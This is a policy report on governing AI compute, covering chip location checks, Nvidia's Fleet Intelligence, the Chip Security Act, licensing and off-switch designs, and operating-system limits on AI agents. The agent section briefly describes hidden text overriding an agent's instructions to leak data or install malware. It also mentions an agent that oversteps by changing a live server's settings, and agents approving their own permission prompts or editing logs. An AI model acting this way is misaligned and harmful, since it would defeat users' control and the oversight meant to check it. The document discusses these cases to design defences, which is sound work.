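Some systems estimate a chip's position from typical internet delays instead of this strict limit. IAPS warns that an owner could mislead them with a private fibre line, which avoids congestion and detours, so replies would arrive sooner than the system expects for that distance. A private line doesn't defeat the strict limit, which assumes a perfect connection.

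Chips near a border are harder to check. A landmark server 300 km from China can rule out China only if the reply takes less than 2 milliseconds, including any signing time the verifier hasn't subtracted. Adding more landmarks helps, because the chip has to be within the distance limit for each one. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes a common arrangement with a dozen or more. Someone has to secure the landmarks and be certain of their locations, since a chip owner who controlled one could make a chip appear close to it.

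### What the chipmaker has to supply

Anyone can time a reply, but confirming which chip sent it requires the chipmaker's help. The chipmaker needs to provide a secret key that the owner can't copy, firmware that uses the key to sign the landmark's random number, and a service that checks the signature against the chip's certificate. Attestation already uses most of these parts, so IAPS thought chipmakers could probably add location checks through software alone. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported in 2025 on a demonstration with an Nvidia H100, in one sentence and without figures. The demonstration supports the case that existing chips can do this, but doesn't show how well the method would work for thousands of chips on busy networks.

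A verifier also needs a list of the chips that should respond. The new owner of a smuggled chip can block the landmark's messages, so without a list the system would find mainly the chips that nobody was trying to hide. If the chipmaker or the government knows that a company bought 1,000 chips and only 900 respond, it can ask the company about the other 100. Some will be broken, in storage or on a network with no outside connection, so officials need to be able to visit when the explanation seems weak.

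A well-equipped smuggler might extract a chip's key, put it in a decoy in Kuala Lumpur and send the real chip to China. Tools for extracting keys exist, including focused ion beams, and Nvidia did not design its confidential computing to stop advanced physical attacks. But if every chip has its own key, the smuggler has to repeat the extraction for each chip. Imperfect protection is therefore more useful here than for guarding model weights, which can be stolen in a single break-in.

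*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead of keys. A program makes different parts of a chip race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they succeed. The order varies from one chip to another, so it can serve as a fingerprint. A random starting number, called a seed, changes the details of the race so that an owner can't reuse an old answer.

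Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 Nvidia H200 chips rented through a cloud marketplace. They ran it ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. For each chip and seed, eight runs served as the registered fingerprint and two as the later check. The program identified the right chip in 98.8% of single checks and in 100% of cases when it used the better of two runs (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

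This is a good result for a first test, but a real system would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips, some of which may be much more alike than any two of these 24. Tee and Happel say they still need to test whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and changes in temperature. They also haven't ruled out that an owner could simulate a chip well enough to produce its fingerprint without having the chip.

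Timing is a further problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a 1% difference, whether from natural variation or from an owner speeding up the chip, is 29 milliseconds. That is long enough for a signal to travel by fibre from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen and back. Tee and Happel recognise that the running time must be consistent and hard to shorten, but they don't report how much it varies. For now, their program could help an inspector confirm that a chip is the one a company bought, but it couldn't by itself show that the chip is in the right country.

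Fingerprinting would make regulators less dependent on the chipmaker's keys, but they would still need the chipmaker's help. Someone has to register every chip before sale, most obviously at the factory, and Tee and Happel say that inside knowledge of the chips would greatly help in testing the method's security.

### How Nvidia's position changed

In 2025 Nvidia opposed most of what lawmakers asked for. It said in August that its chips had no "kill switches" and shouldn't be required to have them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). It also said it did not install tracking devices, Fudzilla reported. An industry group that included Nvidia argued that chip tracking was untested and possibly infeasible, according to Eastland.

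Nvidia was under pressure from China as well as the United States. China's internet regulator questioned the company about possible backdoors, or hidden ways to access its chips, and Nvidia denied that there were any. Nvidia hoped to keep selling in China, so it had little to gain from announcing that it could locate its customers' hardware.

By December 2025 Nvidia had nevertheless built location software and shown it privately. TRT World reported in "Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling" that customers could choose whether to install the software, which would estimate a chip's position from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. It would work first on Blackwell chips, and Nvidia was looking into support for the older Hopper and Ampere chips.

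The software became part of Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring service that Nvidia made generally available in May 2026. Nvidia presented it mainly as a way to find faulty, overheating or idle chips. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported in November that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips. Enrolment was still voluntary for everyone else, and it was unclear whether existing partners had to join to keep their status.

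Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require neocloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions in Congress the next day. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes the company as saying that customers could use Fleet Intelligence to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". Nvidia would also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

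The announcement left out much of what a regulator would need to know. It gave no start date and no exact method for checking location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also did not disclose how it would enforce the requirement or penalise a company that ignored it.

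What an audit would prove depends heavily on how the location is determined. Nvidia's technical description from May says that customers can group machines by the physical or cloud location in which they enrolled them, and it doesn't mention a timing test. If the location in an audit comes only from the customer's entry, it proves little more than a sworn statement would. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), which draws on The Register, describes a stronger method, in which the software collects network delays and other measurements that are authenticated by a certificate installed in the factory. Before relying on the system, a regulator should ask Nvidia where the landmarks are, how it calculates the distance and whether the chip itself signs the timed reply.

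Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software, according to Tom's Hardware. If customers produce the data only when BIS asks for an audit, the bureau may not learn that a chip has moved for months. An automatic alert when chips stop responding would reveal the move sooner, but Nvidia has not said it will send one to the bureau.

Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only for Blackwell and later chips, so an owner could more easily alter the reports from an H100 or H200. Only 374 of the 4,724 chips that Lava found at Chinese addresses were Blackwell, and Fleet Intelligence presumably can't attest most of the others. This gap will shrink as companies replace old hardware, but for now the chips most widely available to smugglers may also be the hardest to check.

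Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* repeats the number, but neither gives a total to compare it with. The number is small by industry standards, since Nvidia's own cloud service has hundreds of thousands of chips. Nvidia hasn't disclosed how many of the 100,000 are outside the United States, or how many can produce attestations. To measure coverage, a regulator would need to divide the number of enrolled chips in each country by the number that Nvidia and its distributors shipped there.

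The requirement also leaves out buyers that aren't neoclouds. Universities and shell companies, both of which C4ADS identified as routes to China, could buy servers without enrolling. A neocloud that enrols honestly can still rent its chips to a Chinese company, because location checks don't show who is using the hardware.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version six days later, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The bill would turn what Nvidia now asks of some customers into a legal duty for exporters of advanced AI chips. The original version would require each chip to have a "chip security mechanism" before export, such as periodic location checks through a server, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI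 Leadership*. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip.

The Foundation for American Innovation says chipmakers could use any suitable software, firmware or hardware mechanism, and potentially direct inspections. They would have to tell the Commerce Department if a chip was found outside the location named in its licence application. The department would also study further safeguards against theft and misuse, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

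The bill excludes kill switches, which disable a chip remotely, and geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside an approved area. It also forbids backdoors, according to the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill. The bill could therefore require a company to detect that its chip had moved to China, but would not require the company to turn the chip off.

These exclusions partly address the industry's objection that location checks would make American chips less trustworthy. Critics compare the bill to the Clipper Chip, a US encryption device from the 1990s that gave law enforcement a way to read private communications. The Center for AI Safety replies that the bill's ban on backdoors rules out anything similar. Location checks also differ technically from the Clipper Chip, since signing a random number doesn't require access to a customer's data. A check can reveal roughly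 where a data centre is, but the operator will usually have told its supplier that already.

Foreign buyers still have some reason to worry. IAPS's list of possible uses includes disabling or slowing down chips whose location nobody can verify. The bill wouldn't permit this, but a later law could, and the hardest part of the technical work would already be done. Chinese officials are unlikely to rely on an exclusion that the US Congress can repeal. Buyers in allied countries would find published source code and landmarks run by an independent organisation more reassuring than a promise from Nvidia. Nvidia has already published the code of the Fleet Intelligence program that runs on customers' servers.

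It is now hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, since Nvidia requires some customers to use a tool that it says can verify location. The objection is still reasonable for older chips, sites near a border and computers with no outside connection. The bill would allow for such cases by letting companies use periodic audits instead, according to another page from the Center for AI Safety. But a company that chose audits for all its customers would bring back the problem of dummy servers.

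CSIS questions whether technical controls can replace enforcement by institutions. They can't, because a missed reply only gives officials a lead. Someone still has to investigate it and impose a penalty, and BIS is short of money for both. A reporting duty could add to the strain for a while by producing more alerts than the bureau can follow up, so the bureau would need a way to rank them, for example by the number of chips involved.

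Companies that sell location checks, such as GeoComply, also have an interest in the bill. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, by ASF and GeoComply, predicts that location verification would become the main way to comply. The think tank CNAS (2025) also recommended location verification, but as a feature that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. That description is more accurate than "tracking", because a fast reply from a chip can rule out distant locations but can't give its exact position.

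The US government had earlier tried to encourage location checks by offering better access to chips. A scheme in the Biden administration's January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule let approved companies import large numbers of chips if they could show that the chips had stayed in the intended country. The rules named delay-based verification as one way to do so, according to Rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, as The Vanguard USA reports.

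The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* (2026). By 11 November the Senate had added the act to its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last congressional leader to agree to include it in the final version, Eastland reports. As of 4 December, both chambers still had to pass that version and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act has a good chance of becoming law.

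According to Eastland, the measure directs the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or "inventory monitoring" that can prevent diversion. Its effectiveness will depend largely on what the department accepts as inventory monitoring. If customers could comply by listing serial numbers and entering an address, a smuggler in Shenzhen could enter a false one. The rule would be much harder to evade if it required each chip to send a signed reply within a set number of milliseconds, and required an inspection of any chip that couldn't.

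## Metering, licensing or disabling AI chips

A chip that fails a location check keeps working. To disable it or limit how its owner can use it, a regulator would need functions that AI chips on sale today mostly lack and that only their designers can add.

**Five controls that a designer could build into AI chips**

| Control | What the chip would do | Who would hold the keys | Rule it could enforce |
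|---|---|---|---|
| Metering | Count its work and sign the total | The chip has its own signing key, which the designer certifies | Owners must report training runs above a set size |
| Link limits | Exchange data at full speed only with chips on an approved list | Whoever signs the list, probably the designer or a regulator | No large clusters without approval |
| Expiring licences | Stop or slow down after a fixed amount of work | A regulator signs the licences; the designer signs the firmware that checks them | Only approved owners may use the chip |
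| Remote disabling | Stop when a regulator withdraws approval | One regulator, or several governments together | Stolen chips stop working; training pauses in an emergency |
| Flexible guarantees | Apply updatable rules through a second processor | Anyone from the owner alone to a group of governments | Any rule that a processor can check |

### Counting computation

The simplest meter would count clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's work. This count would show how long a chip had run but not what it did, whereas laws usually set thresholds in arithmetic operations, such as the 10²⁶ in Executive Order 14110. One chip's count also reveals little about a training run that uses thousands of chips.

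*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to combine the counts from different chips. Each chip would attach a signed receipt to every intermediate result it passes on, recording how much computation went into it. The next chip would add its own computation to the total, and the final receipt would cover the whole model. To protect trade secrets, that receipt could show only that the total was below the legal limit. An owner could also add up the receipts for everything its chips did in a month. If they accounted for the chips' full capacity, the chips could not also have been used for a secret training run.

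Receipts would not reveal that a developer had trained several smaller models as parts of one larger system. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single large model, and suggest setting limits low enough to account for this workaround. On-chip metering is still at an early stage, and Ansari says it lacks working prototypes.

### Limiting the links between chips

Chips that train a large model together have to exchange data constantly, so a regulator could restrict the size of a cluster by limiting the links between chips. Ansari describes one such proposal, which came out of a request for comment by the Bureau of Industry and Security. It would allow less than 1 gigabyte a second between a chip and anything outside its approved group, whereas an H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second inside the group. Chips would confirm each other's identities with keys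 their designer installed.

A limit like this would hardly affect small users. O'Gara and colleagues add that encrypting the links, one way to enforce the limit, would also protect model weights during training. But developers are getting better at training with little communication, so the limit could be obsolete by the time the chips reached customers. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Ansari also found no published analysis of which limit would prevent the largest training runs without harming scientific computing.

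### Licences that run out

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licence as a small signed file containing the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The chip checks the regulator's signature and checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, so no licence can be used twice. It then adds the allowance to a meter that counts down. This method, called offline licensing, works even in a data centre with no internet connection because the owner can deliver the file by hand.

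Petrie wants a regulator to approve licences because a chipmaker might be reluctant to refuse its own customers. The chipmaker could still distribute the licences. It would also keep considerable control over licensing, since it signs the firmware that contains the regulator's public key and could release a version with a different key or no licence check.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A company's chips run at 2 billion cycles a second, and on 1 March each one gets a licence for 5 × 10¹⁵ cycles:

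5 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (2 × 10⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

If the chips run constantly, the licences last until late on 29 March. If the meter counts only working time and the chips work half of each day, the licences last until late April. On 15 March the regulator discovers that the company has broken a rule and refuses to renew the licences. The chips keep working at first, because those in constant use have about 15 days left. If the company has saved a second licence for each chip, it has about 44 days. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops computing and reports that it needs a licence. In a milder version that Ansari describes, the chip slows to 1% of its normal speed, so 1,000 chips do the work of ten.

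A thief would have less time to use stolen chips, because in Petrie's design a chip loses its unused allowance when it loses power. Someone who unplugged the chips to move them would need a saved licence to restart them. Regulators could prevent owners from stockpiling licences by asking for an attestation that the old licence is used up before issuing a new one. Shorter licences would also stop a chip sooner, but they would make honest owners more dependent on the regulator's servers.

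### Why a stop command wouldn't work

A chip's owner controls every message that reaches it and can block a command to stop. Petrie and colleagues therefore think the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely is to refuse to renew its licence.

Petrie (2025) applies the idea to new hardware in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Thousands of small security blocks would each control a simple but essential function, such as addition or the routing of data. A block has no usage allowance when the chip is switched on. It generates a random number, the owner sends this to the regulator, and the regulator signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits, so it contains no secret to steal. To use the chip without permission, someone would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control.

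Petrie designed the blocks mainly to stop a secret $1 billion project from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Resisting a state that has physical possession of the chips is a more ambitious goal. The scheme would also need a very dependable licensing service. Petrie calculates that a million chips with 1,000 blocks each would need 2 billion licences a day if every block needed two. Because a long outage would stop every chip, Petrie recommends making licences valid for days and planning other ways to deliver them, such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices.

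### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

An off-switch can enforce only one rule, and nobody knows which rules AI will need in ten years. James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple therefore proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, in work for the British research agency ARIA. An early description, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), requires that nobody be able to bypass the chip's checks without ruining the chip, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

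In this design, a sealed case holds the AI chip, its memory and a "guarantee processor" that all data must pass through. The processor could sign receipts for computation, check licences, block training runs above a limit, or encrypt model weights so only approved chips could use them. If someone tried to open the case, sensors would erase the secret keys and could also blow fuses to destroy the chip. This mechanism would be separate from the processor so nobody could trigger it remotely.

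The owner could set the rules alone, for example by committing to a rival in a way that neither could revoke for a year. Alternatively, a group of governments could sign each update, and the processor would block any chip whose owner had not installed one for, say, three months. That would let the governments impose increasingly strict rules. To limit their power, the chip could fall back on a permanent set of basic rules, such as unrestricted use in small clusters.

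Dalrymple originally wanted chips to enforce the rules without reporting anything, so no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions probably couldn't achieve this. A processor can't detect whether someone searching for software flaws plans to fix or exploit them. It would also be unwise to trust a new kind of sealed case without inspecting some, and inspectors need a list of owners and locations. These concessions are sensible, but they remove much of the privacy that made the idea attractive.

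*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) mentions a prototype that would use ordinary components and cost less than $5,000 a unit. The prototype, a starting point for other researchers, would not meet all the security requirements. Ansari points out that nobody has published figures for how much the second processor would slow the AI chip.

### Chips already sold

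CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) estimates that developing secure on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years. If leading firms started in December 2026 and the new chips took another four years to spread, enough of them would be in use sometime between 2032 and 2034.

Nobody can add circuits to chips already in data centres, but a firmware update could give some of them a basic licence check. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a robust version would take about six months to develop. Owners would have to install the update, so Petrie suggests making it a condition of the warranty, or of easier export approval for future purchases. These incentives might persuade a large cloud company, but smugglers don't expect either benefit.

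Older chips would matter less as companies bought newer ones. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year (an illustrative rate), chips from before the change would provide at most a sixteenth of the total after four years. That is probably too little to compete with the leading developers, but it could be plenty for running a stolen model or retraining it to stop refusing harmful requests. The delay would also give anyone who disliked the controls several years to stockpile chips without them.

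### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried restricting what customers do with its chips. In February 2021, when miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying large numbers of gaming cards, it introduced a consumer card that detected Ethereum mining and slowed it by roughly half. Nvidia wanted to leave more cards for gamers and sell miners a separate product. Within weeks it accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. It put a stronger limiter on several other cards that spring, but by May 2022 mining software could run on them at full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and Nvidia removed the limiter the following month.

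Gaming cards stayed scarce for much of this time, so it is hard to say how much the limiter helped gamers. It did hinder miners for about a year, even though they had a strong financial reason to defeat it. A delay like that could help in an emergency but wouldn't be enough for a treaty.

Petrie expects licensing to be simpler than the mining limiter because the chip doesn't have to distinguish one type of work from another. The more ambitious FlexHEG rules would require such distinctions. The accidental driver release shows a risk for both, since a chip will accept faulty firmware if it has a valid signature. Petrie recommends testing each version thoroughly and preventing chips from returning to older ones. Nvidia also decided by itself when to end the limiter, so a regulator that relied on a similar restriction would need a law or contract to keep it in place.

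### Nvidia's case against built-in controls

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), Nvidia called built-in controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compared them to the Clipper Chip.

The main proposals don't include secret controls, though Nvidia's argument that secret functions are always dangerous is a good reason to reject any that do. CNAS explicitly rules out hidden monitoring and back doors. Under Petrie's licensing designs, the owner can carry every message to and from the chip, and the FlexHEG code would be public.

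Nvidia's point about consent is harder to answer. The company compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, and contrasts this with phone-finding features that users can choose to turn on. Publishing the code of a compulsory licence wouldn't give the owner a choice. Buyers could accept the licence as a condition of sale, as CNAS says they already do with some commercial hardware, but customers who need Nvidia's chips have few alternatives. Nvidia's own controls haven't always been optional. Buyers of its gaming cards couldn't turn off the mining limiter, and it now requires some foreign cloud companies to use its location software, though neither control lets Nvidia shut down a chip.

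Nvidia also warns that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Thousands of security blocks don't remove this problem, because they protect against a dishonest owner and may all accept licences from the same authority. According to Petrie, an attacker who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences, which would defeat the controls but not shut down anyone's chips, while one who destroyed every copy of the key could eventually disable all the chips permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using separate keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign.

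Splitting the key makes theft harder but can make a shutdown easier. If *k* of *n* parties must sign each licence, a thief needs *k* keys, but *n* − *k* + 1 parties can stop all renewals by refusing to sign. If five of seven governments had to sign, for example, a thief would need five keys, but any three governments could shut down every chip. If one signature were enough, all seven would have to refuse, but a single stolen key would defeat the system. No choice of *k* solves both problems. A permanent right to run small clusters would help more, because it would limit the damage from a lost key or a political dispute. It could also protect many of the medical and air-traffic systems that Nvidia worries about.

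The strongest objection is the risk of political misuse. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling computing would have "significant potential for abuse", and they want several major states to approve every rule. Ansari thinks many states would refuse to let one country hold the power to disable their chips, and the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 gives them a reason to refuse. With a licensing key, the US government could likewise disable chips in other countries, without any company's help once the system was running. Foreign governments would be safer if they held some of the keys, but the US government has little incentive to share them while American companies design most of the chips.

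### China's questions about the H20

China expressed this fear shortly before Nvidia published its objections. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator asked Nvidia about alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had made less powerful to comply with US export rules. Nvidia denied that the backdoors existed, and the regulator released no technical evidence.

A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) points out that remote management tools don't work in a data centre that blocks outside connections. A chip that depended on such a tool would either keep running without the connection or stop working. If H20s had needed hidden licence renewals, customers with isolated data centres would probably have noticed their chips stopping. A dormant function would be much harder to rule out, so Nvidia could not easily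 prove its denial that the chips contain backdoors.

An open licensing system would let Chinese engineers look for hidden functions, but it would also confirm that someone else could turn the chips off. Nvidia had a reason to oppose such a system because it hoped to sell more chips in China, but that hope has since faded. According to Eastland, the company has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although sales of less advanced chips there brought in $2.4 billion in the three months to October 2026.

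### Representative Foster's licensing bill

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former physicist who has designed computer chips, wants to make chip licences compulsory. In 2025, according to Reuters, he was planning a bill to track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, covers only the tracking. Infobae, citing an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that Foster will propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before going online.

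Foster also said that Nvidia representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet the tracking requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this. Even if it is true, tracking is much easier to add than a secure off-switch.

Foster's public description leaves open who would sign the licences, how long they would last and whether older chips would need them. If the Commerce Department signed alone, the system would be simpler to set up but harder to sell abroad. A licence that lasted several months would give a hospital or foreign cloud company time to appeal against a mistaken refusal, but it would also let a smuggler keep using the chips for that long.

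## Controlling AI agents on phones and personal computers

On a phone or personal computer, the operating system has to provide the controls that stop an AI agent from actions such as paying the wrong person, since a licence built into a chip can't do this.

To order a taxi or tidy a folder, an agent has to read the screen and send taps, clicks and keystrokes to other apps. It can read the screen as an image or as the list of buttons and text that the operating system prepares for blind users' screen readers. It may also have to open files and use saved passwords. If an app offers named actions that other programs can call directly, such as "create note", the agent can use those instead of the screen.

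A tool that stops an agent before a risky payment needs much the same access.

### Why the operating system has to enforce the limits

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) warns that text hidden in a document or on a screen can override an agent's instructions and make it leak data or install malware. An agent can also do damage without being tricked. The company's October 2026 blog post *Microsoft Execution Containers* gives the example of a coding agent that is supposed to update a website and decides that the quickest way is to change the live server's settings. The post concludes that "an agent cannot be its own security authority," so something outside the agent has to block the change.

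Giving an agent its own account is the simplest way to limit which files it can open, because operating systems already use accounts to control access to files. An agent that runs under its user's account can open everything the user can, and the computer's records attribute its actions to the user.

If the agent's own app displays permission prompts, an agent that can press buttons can press "Allow" itself. The operating system can put the prompt where the agent can't reach it and withhold the requested file until the user answers. It can also keep the activity log where the agent's account can't edit it.

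A stop button inside the agent's app works only if the agent's software responds to it. The operating system can end the agent's processes and any programs it has started, and lock its account. But it can't reverse a payment or stop work that has moved to the developer's servers, so a pause before irreversible actions is still necessary.

### Windows: separate accounts and containers

In October 2025 Microsoft announced the agent workspace, a separate Windows session in which an agent has its own account and desktop. The user can keep working while the agent runs, and Microsoft promises in *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) that the user will be able to monitor the agent and take over from it. The feature was off by default. Only an administrator could turn it on, and this enabled it for everyone who used the computer.

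The first version let agents read and change files in six common folders, including Documents, Downloads and Pictures. By December, users could choose for each agent whether to allow this always, never or only after a prompt. Microsoft described the settings as covering all six folders together, so someone who wanted help sorting photos might also give the agent access to their tax records. Agents could also open any folder shared with all the computer's users.

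Microsoft then built a broader system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which it previewed in June 2026 and released for general use in October. A developer lists the files and network addresses that an agent needs, and Windows blocks the rest. The agent can't edit the list. There are four types of container, according to Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*:

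- **Process containers** are the lightest and suit code that a model has just written. They also run on macOS and Linux.
- **Session containers** give the agent its own account, desktop and clipboard, for long tasks that involve other apps.
- **Linux containers** run Linux programming tools on Windows.
- **Micro-VMs** are small virtual machines for the riskiest work. They are still experimental.

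The choice of container affects both the limits on an agent and the records of its activity. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) explains that Windows attributes all activity in a session container to the agent's own identity. A process container runs inside the user's environment. In October, Microsoft was still working on using Entra, its identity service, to distinguish agents' activity from people's.

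Developers can run a container in a "permissive" mode, which allows forbidden operations and records them. This helps them work out what an agent needs, but if they forget to switch modes afterwards, only Windows' other protections can block those operations. The reports are available only for process containers on Windows. Microsoft's design principles also include a tamper-evident log, in which any alteration leaves traces. Buyers who need such a log should ask to see it working, because the principles don't guarantee that it has been built.

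The bigger limitation is that developers decide whether their agents use the containers. In October the system supported OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Replit and LM Studio, with agents from Anthropic, Perplexity and Meta to follow, according to JC's *Microsoft transforma o Windows em plataforma para inteligência híbrida* (2026). An agent that a user runs like any other program can still have all of that user's rights. Companies will be able to set their own limits through Intune, Microsoft's service for managing employees' devices, but those policies were still due "soon" according to Millward's *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (2026). Most home users have no administrator to set such limits.

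### Apple and Android: actions inside apps

Apple and Google encourage developers to offer agents specific actions. Apple does this through App Intents. In *App Intents Is The Engine Behind Some of the Most Delightful Experiences*, Cassinelli quotes an Apple engineer who described it as a way to express an app's actions and content "to other parts of the system". A notes app might offer "create note" and "find note" but not "delete everything". This limits an agent much more precisely than permission to press any button would.

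It also gives Apple more influence over apps. In iOS 27, App Intents became the only way for Siri to reach an app, according to codemeetai in *Apple's Worldwide Developers Conference 2026*. Apple publishes standard categories of action. *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, a post on Apple's forum, quotes documentation saying that Siri works "better" with actions that fit one of these categories, but the developer who posted it couldn't tell whether Siri would use other actions at all. A company with an unusual safety function, such as a second person's approval for a bank transfer, should test whether Siri will use it before relying on it.

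Android's equivalent is AppFunctions, available from Android 16 onwards. The functions run on the phone, and Google's Gemini assistant already uses them for calendars, notes and tasks in apps from Google and phone makers, 9to5Google reports. Few other apps supported them when Google (2026) described the system in February 2026, so the company was also developing a way for agents to operate apps through their ordinary screens. This method, ComputerControl, works with any app without modification, according to the developer utzcoz (2026). Gemini may therefore be able to operate apps whose makers never agreed to work with it.

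**What the main operating systems offer outside agents and other apps**

| System | How an agent from another company can act | What separates it from the user | How other apps can limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 11 | Named actions, or clicks and keystrokes | A separate account in session containers; file and network rules in process containers | Hide a window from screen capture |
| macOS | Clicks and keystrokes, once the user grants accessibility and screen-recording permissions | Nothing automatic, though the user can create a second account | Choose which actions to offer; little control over clicks |
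| Android | AppFunctions, if the system grants permission; the accessibility interface, within Google Play's rules | Android keeps each app's stored data apart | Choose which functions to offer; block screen capture |
| iOS | Mostly inside its own app, or through shortcuts the user sets up | iOS keeps apps apart and doesn't let one press another's buttons | Choose which actions to offer |

The iPhone protects its owner best from a badly behaved outside agent, but it is also the device on which an outside company would have the most trouble building a tool to supervise Siri. Such a tool is feasible on a Mac, where two permissions together cover nearly everything on the screen.

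### Signal and Microsoft Recall

Recall, which Microsoft announced in May 2024, takes a screenshot of a user's apps every few seconds and stores the images in a searchable database. Microsoft withdrew it after security researchers and the public objected, then brought it back with changes a year later. The makers of Signal, an encrypted messaging app, thought the new version still put private messages at risk.

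On 21 May 2025 Signal began marking its Windows 11 app with the copy-protection flag that makes a film appear black in a screenshot. Microsoft promised in its documentation that marked content would not appear in Recall or any other screenshot program. Writing for Signal in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*, jlund (2025) explained that the company used the flag because Microsoft had given app developers no setting that blocked Recall alone. Users could exclude an app in Recall's settings, but Signal wanted to protect people who would never look there.

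The flag blocks too much, so users can't take screenshots of their own chats, and some screen readers and magnifiers for people with poor sight may stop working. Signal therefore lets users turn it off after a warning. The flag also protects messages only on the computer where it is set, so Recall could still store a conversation if the other person had turned the flag off.

Signal asked operating system makers to give developers a way to keep built-in AI out of sensitive parts of their apps, and said it would stop supporting any platform that became unsuitable for private messaging. It also pointed out that Microsoft already excluded private browsing windows from Recall. In July 2025 Brave used this exception, which was not available to messaging apps, by making its browser report every tab to Windows as private.

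Signal's Windows 11 app still blocks screenshots by default, and its help page, *Screen Security*, gives Microsoft's Recall feature as the reason. The block depends on a Windows flag, and Microsoft could change what that flag does in an update. But film companies rely on the same flag, so Microsoft has a commercial reason not to change it.

### The Doubao phone

Signal wanted to keep the operating system's own AI out of its app. Chinese app companies wanted the same when the phone maker ZTE released the Nubia M153 on 1 December 2025 with an agent from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, built into the system. The agent, Doubao, could compare prices, place orders and answer messages across apps after one spoken instruction. The phone cost 3,499 yuan (about $495), and ZTE sold it only to developers and people in the industry.

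ZTE had given ByteDance's AI agent, Doubao, INJECT_EVENTS, an Android permission that lets software simulate touches and that phone makers normally reserve for their own system components, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*. Doubao's taps looked the same to apps as the phone owner's. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) reports that banks couldn't tell the two apart, which made fraud harder to detect.

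Within days, the shopping app Taobao, the payment app Alipay and several banking apps had restricted the phone. WeChat, which many people in China need for messages and payments, warned some Doubao users and logged them out. Tencent, which owns WeChat, denied taking any specific action and suggested that the users had triggered existing security controls. This is plausible because bot-detection software would react to simulated taps regardless of who made them. ByteDance then stopped Doubao from operating financial apps, games and apps that pay users rewards, according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025).

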